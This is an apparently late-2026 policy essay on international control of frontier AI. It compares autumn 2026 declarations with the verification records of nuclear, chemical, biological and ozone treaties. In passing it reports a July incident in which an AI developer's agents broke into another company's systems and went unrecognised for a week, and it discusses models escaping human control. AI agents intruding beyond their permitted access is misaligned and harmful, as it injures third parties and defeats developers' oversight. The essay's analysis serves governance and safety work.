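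The index reveals little about catastrophic risk because it combines rights and safety in one score. A body devoted to privacy could get the same score as one devoted to preventing engineered pandemics. Guey and colleagues wrote in June, before the signing, so they had to score the Chinese organisation on its stated plans. They gave it one point out of five on whether it had a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. For now it is mainly a place for countries to seek help with using AI, but if it gains powers over its members' developers, it could reach companies that Western bodies can't.

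### The texts of autumn 2026

Governments made several promises between September and November. None of the texts in the table is a treaty, so a country that ignored one would not break international law.

| Text | Who signed or agreed | Notable absences | Furthest-reaching promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, France, United Kingdom, Japan | Explore creating an international institution |
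| US–China understandings, 26 September | United States, China | All other countries; companies | Set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine countries, nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI | Companies will be able to shut down their own models |

The September call has the most ambitious text. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. The leaders who signed it want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would be close to the monitoring agency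 in Ho and colleagues' list. However, the signatories' countries have few frontier developers, and the leaders promise only to support exploring the idea. The table shows the signatories as of 21 September, and the call stayed open for other leaders to sign.

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto them. This meeting was a briefing convened by France, which argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

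Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports four expert speakers' proposals. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards and fast incident reporting. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. All four wanted some form of common incident reporting, the only function that the United States and China have started to set up together.

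The American government rejected most of the rest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concern about controlling AI was no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took nearly the opposite view and plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

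At a Security Council discussion of AI, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight, while Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China doesn't oppose international oversight within the UN framework. China risks little by supporting oversight in principle while the United States is blocking it, and that support doesn't show whether China would admit inspectors.

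### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration is more detailed, and companies signed it too. Developers commit to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover the stage when the July break-in happened, though OpenAI could already have stopped its agents on 27 June if its staff had understood the alert.

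Other promises are conditional. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice, which makes it easy for a company to refuse. All signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this means little in a country without such standards. The signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents and precursor signals, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

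Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale cross-border damage. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare models and requires no new institution.

The official copies of the Paris call differ in the participants and priorities they list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out Sakana AI. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The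 Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French host's copy, adds verification. This may only be a difference between drafts, but verification would also require the most from the signatories.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so two companies could make opposite decisions about the same test result and both keep their promises. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. No Chinese developer appears on any of the lists.

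### Washington's two tracks

The American government does cooperate with other countries on AI, but mostly for other purposes. In June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity and to form partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). On 16 November the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse (Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026)).

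Japan and the United Kingdom signed in both Paris and San Francisco. Australia, Singapore and the UAE had signed the Call for Control. These governments evidently see no contradiction between wanting common safety rules and belonging to an American technology group. The San Francisco group might help prevent the theft of model weights, which matters for misuse, but it would do little about a model that its own developer can't control.

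The United States has chosen a narrow bilateral arrangement with China. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI", because President Trump dislikes the usual term (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese one.

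The announced wording on the channel is a single sentence that doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or oblige either side to answer. Suppose a swarm of American agents got into a Chinese power company's network. A Chinese official could use the channel to ask whether this was an attack, and an American official could reply that it was an accident. The answer would calm things down only if the Chinese government believed it and the American government knew what had happened, which could take time, since OpenAI took a week in July to recognise its own agents.

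### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that better summits won't end the deadlock, because the main countries and companies want incompatible things. A crisis might end it, they say, by shortening the time for decisions, weakening vetoes and making inaction look worse than cooperation. They cite Chernobyl, which led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new international rules for banks.

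They recommend preparing in the meantime, because crises have often produced bad rules and their case studies suggest that the response works best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaty texts with agreed red lines, written in modules so that countries can adopt the parts they need. AI safety institutes would get formal powers to respond to a crisis, with triggers set in advance. Companies and governments would prepare ways to shut models down, and officials and experts in rival countries would get to know each other beforehand.

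The months since July have partly tested the idea. The break-in hurt one company and killed nobody, but it helped bring about more high-level diplomacy on loss of control than the previous two years had. The leaders who signed the Call for Control cited such incidents as a reason to act. But the diplomacy produced only declarations, not binding rules. A larger crisis might have led to more. Or governments may have signed declarations because nobody had a treaty text ready, in which case Wilkinson and colleagues' advice would have helped even after a small crisis.

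Waiting is dangerous because it could take the catastrophe itself to persuade everyone. The UN panel likewise warns that governments that hold out for conclusive evidence could miss the chance to use it. An engineered pandemic might persuade every government to test models properly, but only after the deaths that testing was supposed to prevent. If a model has permanently escaped human control, a treaty may no longer be able to regulate anything.

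Suppose crises that are serious enough to force an agreement, but not catastrophic, happen at random about once every five years, and catastrophes happen about once every 20 years until an agreement is working. If governments wait for a crisis, there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe comes first. If they then need three years to build the institutions, the total chance of a catastrophe before the agreement works rises to about 31%. If they prepare texts and institutions in advance, so that building takes one year, the chance is about 24%. If they could start the three years of building today, it would be about 14%.

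I chose these rates only to show how the parts fit together, and the calculation generously assumes that the agreement works perfectly.

On these assumptions, preparation removes less than half of the extra risk from waiting. The rest remains because nobody can choose when the crisis comes or how bad it is.

The historical case for waiting for a disaster is also weaker than it looks. Many successful regimes followed a disaster, but looking only at those regimes leaves out the disasters that produced no regime. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. Chesterman believes major change in global institutions requires a crisis, yet grants that governments acted quickly on the ozone layer. A crisis between rivals could also make agreement harder, for example if one government believed the other had caused it on purpose.

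Some of the work, such as developing chip locks and registering chips as they are sold, can't be done in a hurry anyway.

A reasonable argument for going slowly is that early rules may be wrong. Chesterman describes a dilemma in which early action is easy but uncertain, while waiting makes the risks clearer but action harder. This is a reason not to fix a permanent compute limit today, but a much weaker reason to delay steps that governments can easily reverse, such as agreeing on a list of incidents to report, registering new chips or rehearsing a joint response. The United States and China could begin by deciding which events each must report through the channel they have already announced.

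## What nuclear, chemical and biological weapons regimes achieved

Three global treaties are meant to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but only the nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectors. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* suggests judging such an agreement by whether it can detect a significant violation, whether it does so in time, and how other countries respond. The three treaties have failed on different criteria, mostly for reasons that also matter for AI.

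### How inspectors count nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from acquiring them. The other members accept safeguards, which are the records and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate disarmament. According to SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, the nuclear powers also benefit because they remain among the few states with nuclear weapons and keep more influence over their allies.

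Safeguards work because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, unusual plants. Each country declares its plants and how much material they hold. Inspectors then do what amounts to bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of material, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg, it should end with 80 kg. If inspectors measure 78 kg, somebody has to explain the other 2 kg. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

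The IAEA calls the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one bomb a "significant quantity". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the explosion) in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much unused material within about a month, since turning it into a weapon could take only weeks.

Bookkeeping alone can't detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium at the largest plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as much as 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors of a data centre would have the same difficulty with unexplained chip-hours. They would also lack a fixed threshold, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has barely changed since 1945. Ansari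 points out that the EU's compute threshold is static although the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its "significant quantity" every year or two, probably against the wishes of some members.

### What the nuclear treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory a few years later.

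The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much better than most experts expected. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA thought little could be done to strengthen the treaty or its safeguards, and observers have predicted the treaty's collapse ever since. But the record doesn't prove that the treaty prevented proliferation, because most members may never have wanted a bomb.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies that tried to isolate the treaty's effect. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that were very similar on that estimate and other variables. Within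 the matched sample, the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for a non-member and 1.14% for a member.

If those annual chances stayed the same and each year were independent, about 50% of non-members would pursue a bomb within ten years, compared with about 11% of members.

Matching can only remove differences that researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb hide that ambition. CSIS describes three kinds of member that look identical in the data. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. The second wanted them but joined under pressure, and was then held back by inspectors and the threat of sanctions. The third joined under one government and stayed under a later one that regretted joining, because throwing out the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty changed the behaviour of only the second and third kinds. Secrecy also leaves researchers unsure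 when many weapons programmes began and ended, and there are so few cases that reclassifying one or two can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their conclusion, but CSIS thinks the question may never have a definite statistical answer.

There are several rival explanations. Japan and West Germany had American promises to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so they had less need of their own. Building a bomb is also expensive. Allies applied pressure too, as the United States did in the 1970s to get South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues that American power after the Cold War mattered more than the treaty's fairness. During the Cold War, a country that refused to join could sometimes play the two superpowers off against each other. Afterwards it had no rival superpower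 to turn to, and in 1995 the United States secured a permanent extension of the treaty, though many members considered it unjust.

These explanations are compatible with the treaty also having had an effect. Washington could press Taiwan more effectively because it could point to an agreed rule and inspectors could check whether Taiwan was obeying it. The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, though perhaps by much less than the estimated factor of six.

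The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a limited precedent for AI because it restrains countries that don't have the bomb. Its five nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads before or after joining. An AI agreement modelled on it might keep countries other than the United States and China from building a frontier model, but most proposals for slowing development require restraining those two.

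### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq was a party in good standing to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it began a large secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors visited regularly, but they checked only declared material at declared sites, and some of the secret work took place next door to buildings they inspected. Outsiders discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

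The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that widens what a country must declare and where inspectors may go. The declaration covers uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test for microscopic particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but a country planning to cheat can decline it. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

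Inspectors detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium work, but no government found a response that was both strong enough and safe enough to use. When inspections began in 1992, North Korea claimed to have separated a tiny amount of plutonium once. The IAEA used the known decay rates of radioactive isotopes to date the plutonium in its samples, and found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste sites, agreed to freeze its programme in 1994, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

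Chips carry no such record. An H100 used to train a prohibited model last year looks exactly like one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could reconstruct how a chip had been used only from logs and hashes made at the time, so an AI agreement would need recording equipment in place before anyone had reason to suspect a violation.

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose good knowledge of a nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel started bombing that day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kg as of 13 June, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for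 Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Nobody outside Iran can say where that uranium is now. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the quarter before the board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

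In June 2026 the board demanded that Iran grant access but did not refer it to the Security Council (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026)). On 9 September it voted 23–3 to do so, the first such referral in 20 years (Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026)). Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, voted against the referral. When the same procedure was used in 2006, the great powers agreed on using it, and the Council ordered Iran to stop certain activities and then imposed sanctions.

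Iran's ambassador says safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, while its president says the country would accept verification as part of a wider deal. Members of parliament have debated leaving the NPT (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

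Any government considering an AI agreement will notice that Iranian nuclear sites inspected by the IAEA were bombed. Israel presumably had its own intelligence on the sites, so Iran's declarations to the IAEA may have made no difference to the attack. But a country that has to list its data centres will want assurance that the list won't be used to choose targets, and the IAEA couldn't give Iran that assurance.

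Hidden chips would be less durable than hidden uranium. Uranium-235 takes hundreds of millions of years to decay, while a chip needs constant power and cooling and falls behind newer chips within a few years. If inspectors lost track of 10,000 chips, the danger from them would shrink over time, unless the owner could replace them or algorithms improved faster than the chips became outdated.

### Chemical weapons: the stockpiles and the drops

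The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy the ones they have. Many poisons have ordinary uses, so the ban depends on what a chemical is intended for. A factory may hold tonnes of chlorine for treating water but none for use in weapons.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has a staff of about 500 and checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors watched countries destroy their declared stockpiles and still visit a couple of hundred commercial chemical plants in a normal year. Members can't trade some of the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the convention, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

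Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than a decade after the extended deadline. This is the largest verified disarmament of any kind of weapon of mass destruction, but the convention was not the only cause. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, partly to make way for newer chemical weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on large cuts in 1990. By then many generals thought chemical weapons were of little use against troops with protective suits. Governments will probably be more reluctant to give up frontier AI, because they expect it to be useful for almost everything.

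The destruction of the stockpiles was also easy to verify, unlike the deletion of an AI model. An inspector who watches a tonne of nerve agent burn knows that it no longer exists, but copies of a model's weights may remain elsewhere after an inspector watches a company delete them. Inspectors could verify the destruction or removal of chips, so an AI agreement could copy this part of the convention for chips but not for models.

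Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of its arsenal, and an international operation removed or destroyed them during the civil war. But the declaration was incomplete, and investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine several times. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's joint investigation with the OPCW in 2017, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

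Small quantities were even harder to control, because inspectors had little chance of finding a few grams of a chemical agent. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody put Novichok, a nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, on a door handle in Salisbury, England. It nearly killed a former Russian spy and his daughter, and later killed a woman whose partner had found a discarded perfume bottle containing it and given it to her. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. In 2020 a Novichok agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

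Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of having a secret site can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country's territory at short notice. The accused country can't refuse, but it can cover secret equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, an arrangement called managed access. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection.

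No country has ever used this right. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may face a demand in return. After almost three decades without a request, a potential violator has little reason to take the threat of one seriously, although some argue that the threat alone deters cheating. Designers of an AI agreement could avoid the problem by selecting some sites at random, so that no country has to make an accusation. Managed access would let a company cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

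### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its allies may have a veto. Members agreed in the 1980s to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many don't submit anything.

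The Biological Weapons Convention made biological weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them. Arsenals that the convention eliminated are harder to identify. The United States, for example, renounced its programme in 1969, before the negotiations were complete.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.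 In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

The Soviet police state kept a huge biological weapons programme largely hidden for more than 15 years. A modern AI project might need far fewer people, so relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret one would be risky. But one defector, Pasechnik, did make inspection possible in the Soviet case. British and American experts who visited four sites in January 1991 knew from him what to look for, and they found equipment for testing germs as aerosols. Without his information, they might have seen only ordinary research institutes.

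A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because a state can grow a stockpile from a vial when it wants to, instead of hiding one. The tanks that grow anthrax can also make vaccines, and operators can sterilise them before inspectors visit. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations of suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

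The balance of power may explain part of the difference from chemical weapons. European Leadership Network (2024) points out that countries designed the biological convention when there were two superpowers, and the chemical one when the United States dominated. Moscow resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War but had largely stopped by the time negotiators finished the chemical treaty. American dominance did not help in 2001, however, because the United States itself objected.

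The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members and a support office with four posts, while the IAEA has about 2,500 staff. A working group has been discussing compliance and verification since 2023. In December 2024 it failed to reach consensus on a package that included new bodies for reviewing scientific advances and for helping members use biology for peaceful purposes. The group's mandate runs until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

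AI model weights are more like pathogens than uranium, because anyone with one stolen copy can make more. But training a frontier model still takes a building full of chips, which is easier to find than a fermenter, so for now a rule on training could be enforced with inspections like those for nuclear material. Once the weights are outside the company's control, verification would be as hard as it is for biological weapons, and the biological weapons regime has no inspectorate to copy.

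### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The table compares the physical facts that made each kind of weapon easy or hard to check.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of agent, munitions and factories | Very little that matters | Chips and electricity, but not copies of weights |
| Dangerous amount | Fixed by physics | Tonnes for a war, drops for a murder | One vial that can grow | Falls as algorithms improve |
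| Evidence of past work | Isotopes and particles | Residues | Few traces after cleaning | Only records made at the time |
| Effect of destroying it | Permanent | Permanent | Uncertain if anyone kept a sample | Permanent for chips, uncertain for weights |
| Ordinary uses | Power and medicine | Industry | Medicine and food | Most of the economy |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works agree on many of the analogy's limits. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. AI changes much faster than an international body can respond. Governments also disagree about the danger, and no AI equivalent of Hiroshima has settled the matter. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and the release of a model's weights has no nuclear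 parallel.

Hatz finds that most of the value of comparing AI to nuclear weapons comes from warnings, shared concepts and a wider sense of what governments might consider, none of which requires a close resemblance between the two. This is fair, but warnings are much easier to apply to AI than successes. If the IAEA struggled to enforce its findings against North Korea, an AI agency would probably struggle against a great power. But the IAEA's success at counting plutonium doesn't show that an AI agency could count anything equally useful.

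The best argument for a closer comparison between AI and nuclear weapons concerns hardware. Ansari calls compute detectable, quantifiable and excludable, meaning that countries can deny it to a buyer. Enriched uranium has the same properties. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that checking AI could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have handled, if countries focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. The experiments with power meters and current probes give this argument some support, but only for chips that inspectors already know about. Iraq's secret nuclear programme went undetected because inspectors looked only at the material they knew about.

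Another lesson from Hatz's review is that inspectors need a visible difference between what is allowed and what isn't. A 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by examining it. AI chips lack this difference because the same chip can train a banned model or run a permitted one. Designers could create one, for example by sealing slow connections into the data centres that only serve customers. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recommends identifying the functions AI governance needs before choosing an institution to copy. Making banned and permitted uses distinguishable is one such function, and the IAEA's founders mostly didn't have to design it because physics already provided it.

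Countries must also want the agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, attribute the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. An agreement that froze countries' stocks of chips at their present level would leave the United States with about five times as much computing power as China, so China would have good reason to object to it as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

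## What ozone, aviation and financial regimes achieved

Three civil regimes have changed the behaviour of almost every country without using the intrusive inspections that weapons treaties need. The ozone treaty helped factories switch to other chemicals, aviation authorities decide which airlines may land, and a financial body publishes lists of countries that banks then treat with suspicion. Ozone-depleting gases and air crashes have both fallen greatly. The financial regime changed many laws, but there is little sign that it reduced financial crime.

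### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits their production and use, and every country has ratified it.

| CFC limits | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
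|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989, at the 1986 level | 1999, at the 1995–97 average |
| Partial cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Full phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The original Montreal Protocol required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Governments tightened it twice in the next five years as the science and the substitutes improved. They could do this quickly because a two-thirds vote can speed up the schedule for a chemical already covered, and the change binds every member without further ratification. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for updating its compute threshold.

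Poorer countries got extra time and money. The Multilateral Fund pays the added cost of changes such as converting a refrigerator factory. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. That is about $230 million a year, roughly what it costs to train one leading AI model. Compensation for giving up a frontier model would be harder to set than for a factory conversion, which an engineer can price, because nobody knows what a government would want in return.

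The treaty also made it costly to stay out. From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members. They later restricted CFC exports to non-members and imports from them of products that contained CFCs. A non-member that wanted to export refrigerators lost more of its market each time another country joined.

The Montreal Protocol would have worked less well if people had had to give up refrigeration. Substitutes for many uses of CFCs weren't ready in 1987, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had long opposed regulation. The treaty helped bring about the substitutes it depended on by giving DuPont a reason to invest in them. They cost more than CFCs and would have struggled to compete while CFCs remained legal. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

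The substitutes caused a new problem. Manufacturers moved first to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases down HFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. An American-led draft of the amendment was ready years before governments were willing to agree. Chatham House cites that draft as an example of the off-the-shelf treaty texts it recommends for AI.

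### What happened to the ozone layer

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the head of the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere recovers much more slowly. CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 57.5 years, so even if all emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by only 1.7% a year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

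The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories still use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Some of the cuts would have happened without a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early reductions were roughly what countries would have chosen on their own. Their argument is plausible for the easy cuts rich countries made in the 1980s, but much less so for the complete phase-out, especially in countries that needed the fund to pay for it.

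### How scientists caught the missing CFC-11

The decline in the concentration of CFC-11 in the air slowed by about half after 2012, when it should have been speeding up. Making CFC-11 for use in products was banned after 2010, members reported production close to zero, and old insulating foam was expected to leak less of it each year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, worked out the emissions from air samples taken at remote sites. The method resembles a nuclear inspector's bookkeeping:

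emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the atmosphere's total

Sunlight was destroying roughly 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, so if the total in the atmosphere fell by only 46,000 tonnes in a year, another 54,000 tonnes must have been released. Emissions were about that high each year from 2002 to 2012, and had risen to about 67,000 tonnes a year by 2014–2016.

A change in high-altitude winds can slow the destruction of CFC-11, so the measurements alone didn't prove that emissions had risen. Montzka and colleagues had two other pieces of evidence that they had. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50%, which their models could reproduce only if emissions had risen. Air reaching Hawaii in autumn with extra CFC-11 also carried extra amounts of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, a pattern that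 had not appeared before 2013. The winds might still account for up to half of the estimated increase in emissions. Leaks from old foam couldn't easily explain the rest, because the share leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. The most likely source was new, unreported production.

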